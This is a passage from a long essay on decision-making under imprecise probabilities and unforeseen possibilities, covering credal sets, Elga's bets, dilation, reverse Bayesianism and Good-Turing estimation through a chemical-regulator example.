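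Ellsberg offered these choices to prominent theorists. The economist Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa tended to break them, felt guilty, and analyzed the problem further. Savage himself broke them and, when Ellsberg last tested him, wanted to keep his choices. The result also contradicts Knight, who expected such a player to bet as if the chances were equal.

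Bayesians have two good replies. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that people avoid the unknown urn out of habit, because in ordinary life anyone who offers a bet may know something they don't. The other reply appears in a footnote by Ellsberg that mentions Raiffa's experiments with students. If the player may pick her colour, she can toss a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black in the unknown urn. Her chance of winning is then ½p + ½(1 − p), which is one half whatever the mix, so she has no reason to pay extra for the known urn. Ellsberg prevented this by fixing the colour of each bet. The coin toss shows that unknown odds can be harmless when a person can bet on either side. A regulator can't do this, because no licence on offer would pay off if the solvent damaged livers.

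### Credal sets

The philosopher Adam Elga rejects ranges, but his paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) gives a very good example of why people want them. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? Any exact figure, such as 54% or 18%, seems wrong, and more computing power wouldn't help, because the evidence is so unspecific.

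Isaac Levi, Peter Walley and James Joyce proposed representing such a belief by a set of probability functions, called a credal set. In Joyce's version, the set contains every function that the evidence does not exclude. The lower probability of an event is the lowest value that any function in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the highest. (If there is no lowest or highest value, the bound is the limit that the values approach.) Suppose the biologist's lower probability that the residue stops fish breeding is 0.05 and her upper probability is 0.40. Her probability that it doesn't must then range from 0.60 to 0.95. When new evidence arrives, she applies Bayes' theorem to each function separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee in which each member holds precise opinions.

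Cedric Smith had allowed the buying and selling prices for a ticket to differ, and Walley interpreted the lower and upper probabilities as those two prices. Keynes had already denied in 1921 that every probability can have a numerical value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*.

The set contains more information than the intervals. In the urn with three colours, the probability of black runs from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of yellow. But the two add up to 2/3 in every function in the set, so "black or yellow" has a probability of exactly 2/3. Many theorists also require the set to contain all averages of its members, though *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) points out that the definition doesn't. If someone knows that a coin lands heads either 20% or 80% of the time, this requirement adds 50% to her set,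 even though she knows the coin isn't fair.

Levi and Walley insisted that lacking a precise probability differs from having one and being unable to find it by introspection. The choices Ellsberg described support them, because a player with a hidden precise probability would make choices that fit that number, and no single number fits these choices. A credal set can explain them if her probability of red from the unknown urn ranges from 0 to 1 and she judges each bet by its lowest chance of winning. Whichever colour she bets on, that chance is 0 for the unknown urn and 0.5 for the known one, so she prefers the known one. Ellsberg's own rule was less extreme. It averaged a best estimate with the worst case, giving the estimate more weight the more the person trusted it. With an estimate of 0.5 and a weight of 0.8, the unknown urn scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, so the player still prefers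 the known one.

A credal set also spares the biologist from choosing one description of the fish over which to spread her belief evenly. If she puts all three of her candidate priors in the set, her probability that the next fish is sterile ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. After she finds that 49 of 98 fish are sterile, the range narrows to 0.495 to 0.505. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, claims this kind of advantage for ranges and offers a solution to van Fraassen's cube factory. This is probably the best argument for ranges, because it doesn't rely on anyone's preferences among bets.

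### Four rules for deciding

With a credal set, an option no longer has one expected utility, so the regulator needs a further rule. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2003), in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, compared three rules on a small example, which adapts easily to the solvent. Suppose the regulator must choose a filter for factory waste water. The residue is either oily or water-soluble, and her probability that it is oily runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The payoffs are the fraction of the residue that each filter removes:

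| Filter | If the residue is oily | If it is soluble | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil filter | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Resin filter | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Combined filter | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Hurwicz mixture, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, can be added to their three rules:

| Rule | What the regulator may choose | Result |
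|---|---|---|
| Worst-expectation rule | The option whose lowest expected utility is highest | Combined filter |
| E-admissibility | Any option that is best under at least one probability in the set | Oil filter or resin filter |
| Maximality | Any option, unless another single option beats it under every probability in the set | Any of the three |
| Hurwicz mixture | The option with the highest α × highest expected utility + (1 − α) × lowest | Combined filter if α is below 0.3, oil or resin filter if it is above |

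Whatever the probability, either the oil filter or the resin filter removes at least half the residue on average, so the combined filter is never the best and E-admissibility excludes it. But the combined filter does better than the oil filter when the probability of an oily residue is below 0.4, and better than the resin filter when that probability is above 0.6. Maximality therefore permits the combined filter, even though no probability in the set recommends it. Maximality excludes it too if the regulator can fit oil filters in half the factories and resin filters in the other half, because this removes half the residue for certain. Walley proved that E-admissibility and maximality always agree when a person can mix her options in this way, provided that the set of probabilities includes its own limits.

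The worst-expectation rule includes both Bayesian and precautionary thinking as extreme cases. Troffaes (2007) explains in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that the rule becomes maximin when the set contains every probability function, and reduces to ordinary expected utility when the set contains only one. It usually selects a single option even when the person knows nothing. Under maximality and E-admissibility, the list of permitted options shrinks as the person learns more, but it can include every option at the start, which Nakharutai, Destercke and Troffaes (2024) regard as a practical problem.

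None of these rules makes a person more cautious about disasters whose odds she knows. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) points out that they still average over outcomes, so they can lead her to accept a severe risk with known odds.

A range can change the decision about the licence, too. With a single probability of 0.10 for liver damage, granting it was worth 6 units. If the probability instead runs from 0.05 to 0.40, granting it is worth from 8 units down to −6. Under the worst-expectation rule the regulator refuses it. Under maximality or E-admissibility she may do either, and under the Hurwicz mixture she grants it if α is above about 0.43. So two regulators with the same credal set can disagree without either being mistaken about the evidence.

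### Elga's two bets

A bookmaker can't make a Dutch book against someone merely because she uses a range of probabilities. If she accepts only bets that she strictly prefers over not betting, each has a positive expected value under every probability in her set. Their total does too, so it can't be a loss in every state. Schervish and colleagues give this proof for the worst-expectation rule, E-admissibility and maximality.

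Elga showed that someone who uses a range of probabilities can still miss a certain gain. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker offers her A and then, immediately afterwards, B. She knows that both offers are coming and learns nothing about the weather in between. If she takes both, she wins one and loses the other, for a certain profit of $5.

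If the probability of rain is p, A is worth 15 − 25p dollars, so a person with a precise probability accepts it if p is below 0.6. B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, so she accepts it if p is above 0.4. Every number is below 0.6 or above 0.4, so she takes at least one of the bets. If her probability instead ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, A is worth between −$5 and $12.50, and B between −$7.50 and $10. Under maximality or E-admissibility, she may refuse A and then B, although accepting both would have guaranteed her $5.

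Elga also argued against the obvious repairs. The bettor could act as if her probability were the midpoint, 0.45, but she would then value a $100 ticket on rain at exactly $45, which restores the false precision. She could narrow her range to between 0.6 and 0.8 after refusing A, but then she would have become more confident of rain just by turning down a bet. She could also resolve to accept B if she has refused A, but Elga replied that if she cares only about money, B offers her the same prospects whether or not anyone offered her A first. He concluded that perfect rationality requires a precise probability.

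Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) withdrew part of the argument. He conceded that a person who follows the worst-expectation rule and thinks ahead will take both bets. She foresees that if she refuses A, she will also refuse B, because B alone could have a negative expected value, and she will end up with nothing. She therefore accepts A, knowing that she will then want B as well because together they guarantee $5. Several philosophers, including Chandler in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, found that a decision rule for probability ranges can prohibit refusing both bets.

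Defenders of maximality need a different answer. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele argue that refusing both bets can be permissible. If it could not be, they say, Elga's reasoning would also prove that no two goods are ever incomparable. Lennertz, in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, follows Sarah Moss in suggesting that a person with a range identifies with one precise credence when she acts. She would then not give up the $5, but this comes close to Friedman's view that people may be treated as if they had precise probabilities. Elga's conclusion still has supporters, such as Grilo (2026), who reposted *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* on a forum.

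The bets do show that maximality is a bad rule for making related decisions one at a time. A regulator could avoid the loss by considering both offers together, since refusing both is worth $0 and accepting both is worth $5 under every probability she has. This is a reason to change how she makes decisions, but it doesn't show that she has, or ought to have, an exact probability of rain.

### Dilation

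Roger White's objection concerns what happens when someone whose probability is a range gets new evidence. Suppose the biologist's probability that the residue stops fish breeding ranges from 0 to 1, but a colleague knows whether it does. He paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes the true answer, "it does" or "it doesn't", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and she sees it land with "it does" facing up. What is her probability that it landed heads?

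Before looking, she gave heads a probability of 1/2. Let x be her probability that the residue does stop breeding. The coin can show "it does" in two ways. It may have landed heads when that answer is true, with probability x/2, or tails when it is false, with probability (1 − x)/2. These add up to 1/2. By Bayes' theorem, her new probability of heads is (x/2) ÷ (1/2) = x. Since x can be anything from 0 to 1, so can her probability of heads. Had the coin shown "it doesn't", her probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which also runs from 0 to 1.

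This widening is called dilation. White found it absurd because she knows in advance that she will lose her precise opinion whatever the coin shows. He argued that if she knows what her opinion will be, she should hold it now.

The best reply is that the coin does carry information about heads. A colleague with a precise probability of 0.9 that the residue stops breeding would now be 90% confident of heads, and one with 0.2 would be 20% confident. The coin is uninformative only for someone whose x is exactly one half. The biologist is like a committee of such people, who agreed about the toss and now disagree for good reasons. The two results also leave her in different states, even though the interval is the same. If she sees "it does", heads means the residue is harmful, and if she sees "it doesn't", heads means it is harmless. Each function in her set still satisfies White's principle,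 since x and 1 − x average one half.

Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, show that a much broader class of theories, not only those that use credal sets, treats similar losses of opinion as rational. Molinari, in *Deference principles for imprecise credences*, distinguishes a weaker and a stronger way for someone with a range of probabilities to defer to her future opinions, and defends the stronger one for a person who is certain to update by the usual rule.

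These replies explain the belief, but they don't solve the practical problem. If the biologist is offered a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails while the coin is covered, she accepts, because its expected value is $2.50. Once she has seen the writing, the bet's lowest expected value is −$10, so under the worst-expectation rule she declines. If she foresees this, she should pay up to $2.50 not to look. Elga notes in his errata that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. A Bayesian with a precise prior never has to, because free information can't lower her expected utility.

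*Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (Iskandar 2026) shows that the same rule can also make information seem more valuable than it would be under any single probability. In the filter example, if the regulator could find out for certain whether the residue is oily, she would always remove all of it. Knowing this is worth between 0.25 and 0.5 under the individual probabilities in her set, but 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 under the worst-expectation rule. This result is welcome to anyone who, like Stirling, wants precaution to mean investigating further before deciding, but the coin example is a serious problem for them.

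### Belief inertia

A wide enough range can also prevent learning altogether. Suppose the regulator's range for liver damage runs from 0 to 1, and the rat test comes back positive. A prior of x becomes 0.8x ÷ (0.2 + 0.6x), so 0 stays at 0, 1 stays at 1, and every value in between still has some prior that leads to it (a prior of about 0.0025 leads to 0.01, for example). The range therefore still runs from 0 to 1, and twenty more positive tests wouldn't change it. Excluding exactly 0 and 1 doesn't help, because the remaining priors still come arbitrarily close to both.

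This objection did not persuade Walley. He thought complete ignorance was a trivial state from which nobody should expect to learn, and he recommended ranges nearly as wide as the full range from 0 to 1. If the regulator starts with a range of 0.01 to 0.99, five independent positive tests raise it to between 0.91 and almost 1. Bradley likewise argues that inertia doesn't affect a large class of credal sets.

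The biologist can start with no opinion about the next fish and still learn quickly. Suppose her set contains every Beta(a, b) prior in which a and b are positive and add up to 2. Before she examines any fish, her probability that the next one is sterile can be anything between 0 and 1. After she has examined 98 fish and found 49 of them sterile, it lies between 0.49 and 0.51.

But she could do this only because she excluded stubborn priors. Someone who started with Beta(9999, 1) would still be 99.5% confident, after the same 98 fish, that the next one is sterile. The biologist had no data against that prior before the first fish, so if her set has to include everything the evidence leaves open, as Joyce's version suggests, it must include stubborn priors and she will hardly learn. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem extends far beyond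 the simple cases. Some theorists would drop any prior that gave a tiny probability to what she then observed, which would eliminate Beta(9999, 1) after a few fertile fish. That is sensible, but it changes the rule for updating. Either way, a useful range depends on a judgment about which priors to take seriously, and evidence alone doesn't settle that.

### Is a best guess still better?

In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that the regulator need not pick a best guess and act on it, though many people who accept all this would still tell her to. His main example is whether pausing AI development would make a catastrophe more or less likely, but the argument is general. He says that when considerations conflict and nothing shows how to weigh them, a person may judge that one event is neither more likely than another, nor less likely, nor equally likely.

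Someone who lacks a preference behaves differently from someone who is indifferent. If the probability of liver damage ranges from 0.05 to 0.40, the licence is worth between −6 and 8 units, and under maximality the regulator has no preference between granting and refusing it. If the company adds a benefit worth half a unit, the licence is worth between −5.5 and 8.5, and she still has no preference. Had she been indifferent, even the smallest added benefit would have made her prefer to grant it. Lacking a preference can therefore show up in what people do, which matters for Savage's completeness axiom.

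DiGiovanni also denies that there is one right way to reduce a range to a single number. Suppose the solvent damages the liver only if it reaches it and is toxic there, and that the regulator's probability for each step, given the one before, runs from 0.2 to 0.7. The probability of damage then runs from 0.04 to 0.49, with a midpoint of 0.265. If she instead takes the midpoint of each step first, she gets 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. The threshold for refusing the licence was 0.25, so she refuses it on the first calculation and grants it on the second. He accepts that she would name some figure if forced to, but he thinks this shows only what she would say under pressure, and that she can take it into account without adopting the figure as her belief. Some cite the success of precise forecasts in geopolitics, but he similarly thinks this leaves open how precise to be about unfamiliar matters.

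The usual objection to a range is that its two limits are no less arbitrary than a single number. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that ranges face the same complaint of arbitrariness that was supposed to motivate them. Once their defenders accept that the limits are inexact, she says, the view becomes one with precise probabilities, on which people are uncertain what to believe. DiGiovanni admits that the limits are vague but replies that a range is at least less arbitrary than a point.

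He may be right about the belief, but the problem is worse for decisions. Under the worst-expectation rule, the regulator grants the licence if her upper probability is 0.24 and refuses it if it is 0.26. Under maximality, the same change takes her from having to grant it to being free to refuse. Both outcomes depend on the upper end of the range, which she can justify least. A range is most useful when its exact limits don't matter. If the probability of damage runs from 0.02 to 0.10, she should grant the licence under all four rules, and arguing over the exact figure would be pointless.

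DiGiovanni also concedes that maximality permits a great deal when people try to judge how their actions will affect the distant future. He attributes this to the ambition of that goal, since the rule gives sensible results in everyday matters. For example, wandering blindly into a road is more dangerous than using the pavement under any probability worth considering. Where maximality permits several options, he suggests choosing among them on other moral grounds, and Levi also had further criteria for choosing among E-admissible options. Adding such criteria is reasonable, but it means that in hard cases the range of probabilities does not determine the choice.

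### What a range concedes to Knight

Anyone who uses a range accepts Knight's main point, that the grounds for a probability matter. The worst-expectation rule goes further than Knight did, because a person who follows it and prefers the known urn acts differently when the odds can't be measured, even in a single case. Ranges also provide a reasonable version of Stirling's "uncertainty" corner, in which the evidence supports many probabilities without singling one out.

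Levi and Walley still apply probability in these cases. Every member of a credal set is an ordinary probability function, and the person updates each one by Bayes' theorem. Even a range from 0 to 1 is a statement about the probability of a named event. Their work therefore doesn't support the view that no probabilities exist outside the corner marked "risk". But a Bayesian who insists on a single number still has to explain how the biologist should choose among her three descriptions of the fish.

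A credal set doesn't solve the problem of ignorance, because all its functions spread their probability over the same list of outcomes. However far the regulator widens her ranges for liver damage and sterile fish, the solvent's third harm will still not be on the list. She could add the catch-all hypothesis and give it a range too, say from 0 to 0.2. But widening that range would not give her the two other figures she needs: the value of a harm she can't describe, to calculate an expected utility, and the probability of a positive rat test if that harm is real, to update by Bayes' theorem.

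## Formal arguments about possibilities nobody has thought of

Suppose the regulator grants the licence, and a year later fish start dying in the river below one of the factories. The staff biologist can think of two explanations. She gives a probability of 0.6 to poisoning by the residue and 0.4 to a virus. Then a visiting botanist suggests an explanation that nobody on the staff had thought of. The residue might be feeding algae, which use up the river's oxygen at night and suffocate the fish. What probability should the biologist give this explanation?

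Her two figures already add up to 1, so if she keeps them, she must give the algae a probability of 0. Under Bayes' theorem, no later evidence can raise it. Romanovskiy (2022) points out in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that* that a physicist in the same position would have had to give Einstein's general theory of relativity a probability of 0 on first hearing of it, and to keep it there whatever the evidence.

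Philosophers call it awareness growth when someone considers a possibility for the first time. This is harder for a Bayesian to handle than the biologist's earlier doubts about how many fish would become sterile, because there she knew the possible answers, from none to all, and could spread her belief over them. Savage's theorem likewise starts from a fixed list of states. Bayesians claim that a person can always name a probability, but she needs a possibility to assign it to, and the biologist had not thought of algae until the botanist mentioned them.

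### The catch-all hypothesis

The standard repair is the catch-all hypothesis, which the philosopher Abner Shimony named in 1970. The biologist reserves a probability of, say, 0.2 for "none of the above". When someone suggests the algae, the biologist can take their probability from the 0.2 and keep the rest for other possibilities nobody has thought of yet.

In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, the philosopher Chloé de Canson (2024) quotes several colleagues who thought nobody could say how much probability to leave for possibilities not yet thought of. Leah Henderson and her co-authors, for instance, saw "no particularly principled way" to choose the figure.

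Kyle Stanford, a philosopher of science, argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that their evidence supported just as well as the theories they accepted. His main cases were nineteenth-century theories of heredity, including Darwin's. He reasoned that today's scientists have probably overlooked serious alternatives too. This is a good reason not to give the catch-all a tiny probability when the question is what matter or heredity is ultimately made of. It is a weaker reason in the case of the fish, since biologists have explained many fish deaths and can check their explanations. Scientists can also overlook a theory without overlooking any harm.

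John Earman, another philosopher of science, raised a further problem in 1992. If the probability of every new theory comes out of the catch-all, later theories get less and less. Suppose the catch-all starts at 0.2 and each new theory gets half of what is left. The first gets 0.1 and the fifth gets about 0.006, even though most people would expect another surprise after four in a row.

The second difficulty arises when new evidence comes in. Suppose the biologist began with 0.5 for poison, 0.3 for the virus and 0.2 for the catch-all, then learns that all the fish died at night. She thinks night-time deaths had a probability of 0.2 if the cause is poison and 0.1 if it is the virus. To use Bayes' theorem, she also needs their probability if the cause is something she has never thought of. Her probability of poison rises to about 0.75 if she sets this figure at 0.02, but falls to about 0.34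 if she sets it at 0.8. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded that nobody could supply the figure "with any reliability".

Salmon and Shimony both recommended calculating only within the list. Poison is now 10/3 times as likely as the virus, whatever figure the biologist chose for the catch-all. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) describes the same feature in statistics, where Dennis Lindley called it "extending the conversation": an analyst can add a new model without changing the ratios among the old ones. Romanovskiy likewise argues that the catch-all should have neither a prior nor a probability for the evidence, and favours a proposal by Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn that leaves both indefinite. A scientist comparing two theories may need only the ratio, but a regulator who ought to withdraw the licence once poisoning is more likely than not needs the probability itself, and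 she can't work out from the ratio whether it is 0.75 or 0.34.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) proposes a more ambitious repair, a list that already contains every reasonable hypothesis. Each hypothesis gets a prior of 2 to the power of −K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. A hypothesis that needs 10 bits gets about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 gets about one in a million. When the botanist mentions algae, the biologist would look up the prior for that hypothesis and update it on everything she has seen. But no program can work out K for every hypothesis, so in practice she would need an approximation. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) draws on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that every prior a computer can calculate gives a probability of 0 to some hypothesis that a computer could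 also calculate. Any version of the list that she could use would therefore still have gaps.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Two economists, Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, approached the problem from the other end. They asked how a person should revise her beliefs once the new possibility has turned up. Their rule is that the old possibilities keep their ratios. If P stands for her probabilities before and P⁺ for those after, then for any two incompatible possibilities A and B on the old list:

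P⁺(A) ÷ P⁺(B) = P(A) ÷ P(B)

Suppose the biologist gives the algae a probability of 0.2. This leaves 0.8 for the other two, so poison goes from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the virus from 0.4 to 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Poison is still one and a half times as likely as the virus. If she later rules out the algae, she uses Bayes' theorem to divide both figures by 0.8, which returns them to 0.6 and 0.4. The rule is called "reverse" because it runs this ordinary step backwards.

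It doesn't say where the 0.2 comes from. The biologist could have picked 0.02 or 0.7 and kept the same ratio. Still, the rule seems sensible here, because the botanist's remark gives her no reason to prefer poison to the virus or the virus to poison. (Experimenters have since tested whether people follow it.)

The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson found cases in which it isn't sensible to keep the ratio between two probabilities fixed when a new possibility comes to mind. In one of several counterexamples in their paper *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, a man's partner tells him she has to work late, and that evening he sees her going into his best friend's house. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not merely warm friends. Someone then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which hadn't crossed his mind. Relative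 to a warm friendship, an affair now seems much less likely to him than it did before, and he isn't being irrational in changing his mind this way.

A defender of the rule can say that adding the party to the list first left the ratios the same, and that the man then learned something that changed them. Steele and Stefánsson object that he learned nothing more after hearing the suggestion, so the defender has invented the second step to save the rule.

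The defender could do better by going back to what the man believed before that evening. Suppose he gave an affair a probability of 0.05 and friendship 0.95, and thought a secret visit had a probability of 0.5 if they were having an affair but only 0.005 if they were friends. By Bayes' theorem, the visit raised his probability of an affair to about 0.84. When he thinks of the party, he realizes that friends might well meet secretly and raises the 0.005 to 0.1. Starting again from 0.05 and 0.95, he gets about 0.21. The ratio between the probabilities of an affair and friendship stays the same in his original beliefs and changes only in those that already took the visit into account. This works for the birthday party, but it requires knowing what he believed before the relevant evidence came in. People often can't work that out for their own beliefs, since they learned most of what they know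 long ago and in no clear order.

Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, describes a deeper problem. A guest in Bob's flat hears singing from the shower. She knows that Bob is a tenant and that his landlord lives there too, so she gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. Then it occurs to her that there may be a second tenant. She had already given 0.5 to both "Bob is singing" and "a tenant is singing", so if all the old ratios stay the same, these two remain equal and the second tenant gets a probability of zero. She could instead keep only the ratio between Bob and the landlord and reduce both equally to make room for the second tenant, which seems reasonable.

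Now suppose she is about to see a coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then discovers that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. Formally the case is the same, with heads in place of the landlord and the lion in place of Bob. But the coin is fair, so heads should stay at 0.5 and all of Stonehenge's probability should come from the lion. A rule based only on the old list and its probabilities must treat the two cases alike.

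The difference also matters to the regulator, who may ask whether the residue is to blame for the dead fish. Before the botanist spoke, the probability that it was to blame was 0.6. Now the residue could have killed the fish in two ways, through poison or through algae, with a total probability of 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68.

Steele and Stefánsson conclude that no general rule governs awareness growth, and that the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities should stay the same only when the new possibility is irrelevant to the choice between them. That seems right, but it reduces the rule to advice that a person can follow only after judging for herself what is relevant.

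Evan Piermont, an economist, has tried to work out how much of Bayes' theorem still applies when people learn of possibilities they hadn't considered. In an example from *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2021), a patient gives diseases A, B and C probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. His doctor then tells him that C has two variants, which he didn't know, and that his tests have ruled out the second. If he thinks each variant accounted for half of C's probability, he removes 1/8 and rescales the rest to 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. He might have divided C differently, but A must stay twice as likely as B, because the news concerned only C. When the evidence is unrelated to anything on the old list, though, Piermont's rule allows almost any change of belief. The regulator would be in that situation if the solvent's third harm were discovered.

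### Foreseeing that a surprise will come

People often know that their list of possibilities is incomplete but can't say what is missing. Steele and Stefánsson say in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people learn to recognise the conditions in which surprises are common, such as new technologies and very complicated decisions. Someone may go to a film festival, for example, because she hopes to discover a genre she has never heard of.

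They propose a rule for such a person. Her probability for something now should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have once she is more aware. Suppose she is planning a day at the beach and gives sunshine 0.4, cloud 0.4 and some other weather, which she can't name, 0.2. If she expects to raise the 0.2 to 0.3 once she can name it, she should raise it now. Otherwise a bookmaker who knows how she plans to change her probabilities could make a Dutch book against her. The rule allows the ratios between her old probabilities to change. For example, she may think she is equally likely to end up with 0.6 for sunshine and 0.2 for cloud, or the other way round. The average for each is still 0.4, although she is sure that she will come to consider one three times as likely as the other.

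This makes the size of the catch-all less arbitrary than its critics feared. If the biologist looks through her last 50 investigations and finds that her first list missed the true cause in 15 of them, she has a reason to give the catch-all a probability of about 0.3 in the next one. The rule doesn't help someone who has no idea what she will think later, and Steele and Stefánsson exclude cases in which an experience changes a person so much that she would not trust her later self.

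A decision also requires a value for the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson's main example is solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policymaker might favour it under every outcome she can describe and still reject it because she fears outcomes she can't describe. They show that this is compatible with maximising expected utility. In the solvent's case, suppose the licence is worth 6 units on average if the list is complete, and the regulator gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1. If she refuses the licence, she must value the unknown outcome at −54 or worse, since 0.9 × 6 − 0.1 × 54 = 0. Karni and Vierø (2014) similarly extended their own theory to include a utility for consequences that nobody can yet imagine and that may not exist.

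But this calculation infers the −54 from her refusal, so the figure can't also be her reason for refusing. If a colleague grants the licence, that shows only that his figure is higher. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that she could base the figure on history, since unforeseen effects of major technologies have often been harmful. They also mention a beneficial surprise. When scientists first linked up computers the size of small houses in the late 1960s, hardly anyone foresaw people carrying most of human knowledge in their pockets. Because history includes large surprises of both kinds, it doesn't determine even whether the figure should be negative.

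### De Canson's defence

De Canson thinks the critics gave up on the catch-all too quickly. As she reconstructs their argument, nobody understands what a catch-all means, so nobody can tell how it relates to the evidence, and so it can't have a reasonable probability. She replies that people can know a good deal about a possibility they can't describe. For example, someone who has never heard of short stories might be given a wrapped book and be able to think of only two kinds, novels and poetry. If the friend who gave it to her loves experimental writing, she can be fairly confident that it is neither. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many theories have failed can be confident that nobody has yet formulated the correct one.

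She adds that familiar possibilities can be just as hard to judge. A layperson told that the candidates for a fundamental theory of physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity understands them no better than "something else", and may have no idea which is more likely. If such ignorance were a reason not to assign a probability, it would rule out much of what Bayesians do.

On her account, an orthodox Bayesian has to include the catch-all anyway, because anyone who has a probability for "poison or a virus" also has one for "neither". Awareness growth then means dividing an existing possibility more finely. The biologist splits "neither" into "algae" and "something else", while poison and the virus remain the same possibilities as before.

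De Canson points out in *On Algebra Relativisation* that leaving out the catch-all has an odd consequence. Steele and Stefánsson describe a filmgoer who can think of only thrillers and comedies. If her list contains nothing else, "a thriller or a comedy" has a probability of 1, and she ought to bet her life on it. That is absurd, because being unable to name another genre is no reason to think that none exists. This is a strong argument against treating the list as complete merely because nobody can add to it.

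Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp a proposition as broad as "every other way the world might be". But in *Beyond Uncertainty* they allow a more modest catch-all, which covers whatever a person suspects she has left out. They differ from de Canson mainly over people who have no such suspicion. A regulator who has read about the ozone layer suspects that she has left something out, so both sides would include a catch-all in her list of possibilities.

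The regulator needs evidence to get a usable number from de Canson's argument. In her book example, the probability comes from knowing the friend's tastes. The equivalent for the solvent would be a record of how often similar chemicals did harm that nobody had listed when they were licensed, which would let the regulator defend a figure. Without that record, de Canson has shown that the regulator may assign a probability to the catch-all, but hardly anything about how large it should be. She accepts that some catch-alls are harder to judge than others, and thinks a range of probabilities for them is worth exploring.

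The regulator can make some progress on the evidence problem. Suppose she gives liver damage a probability of 0.10, some unlisted harm 0.05 and no harm 0.85 (ignoring combinations), and the rat test comes back negative. Toxicologists design tests for the harms they know, so it's reasonable to guess that solvents with an unlisted harm test negative as often as harmless ones. The probability of liver damage then drops to about 0.03, as it did before, while that of an unlisted harm stays at about 0.05 and is now the larger of the two. This fits the history of CFCs, which manufacturers valued for being neither poisonous nor flammable. The regulator can therefore say something about how the catch-all relates to her evidence, but mostly that standard tests should not reassure her about it.

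### When the chance of something new can be estimated

People can estimate the chance of a surprise quite well in one situation, when they have counted how often each kind of event has occurred. Suppose a safety office has logged 200 incidents at chemical works and sorted them into 30 kinds, such as burst pipes and mislabelled drums. Ten kinds have occurred only once. The Good-Turing rule, which Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed out of their wartime codebreaking, divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of incidents. The probability that the next incident will be of a new kind is therefore about 10 ÷ 200, or 5%.

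We can see why this works by removing one incident from the log. That incident would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199 if it was the only one of its kind, as ten of the 200 are. The office doesn't need to imagine what the next new kind might be.

The estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the rule's worst-case average squared error between 0.608/n and 0.617/n, where n is the number of observations. For 200 incidents, this means a typical error of about 5.5 percentage points, larger than the estimate itself.

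Small probabilities are a bigger problem. If every kind in the log had occurred at least twice, the rule would put the chance of something new at 0, although the true chance might be one in a thousand or one in a million. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can reliably estimate such a chance to within a given percentage of its true value without assumptions about how common the various kinds are. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, 2018) explains that it is enough to assume that the frequencies of rarer and rarer kinds fall off in a certain regular pattern. The Good-Turing estimate then becomes accurate as the log grows. But the office would have to assume that the pattern continues among kinds it has never seen.

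A Bayesian can also state the chance of a new kind as a subjective probability. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, derives several formulas for this from a person's preferences among bets. The most general is:

P(new kind) = (α × number of kinds so far + θ) ÷ (number of incidents so far + θ)

Here θ reflects how strongly the person expected new kinds at the outset, and α (at least 0 but below 1) reflects how much each new kind leads her to expect more. A rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan published in 1838 sets α to 0 and θ to 1. After 200 incidents it gives 1/201, or about 0.5%. With α at 0.3, the same log gives (0.3 × 30 + 1) ÷ 201, or about 5%. She can tell which value of α fits better if the log is long, but otherwise the choice is largely a matter of judgment. Schipper also shows that these formulas obey reverse Bayesianism,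 meaning that the probabilities of the kinds already in the log keep the same ratios to one another when a new kind appears. This makes sense because a new kind of accident is no evidence about whether pipes burst more often than workers mislabel drums.

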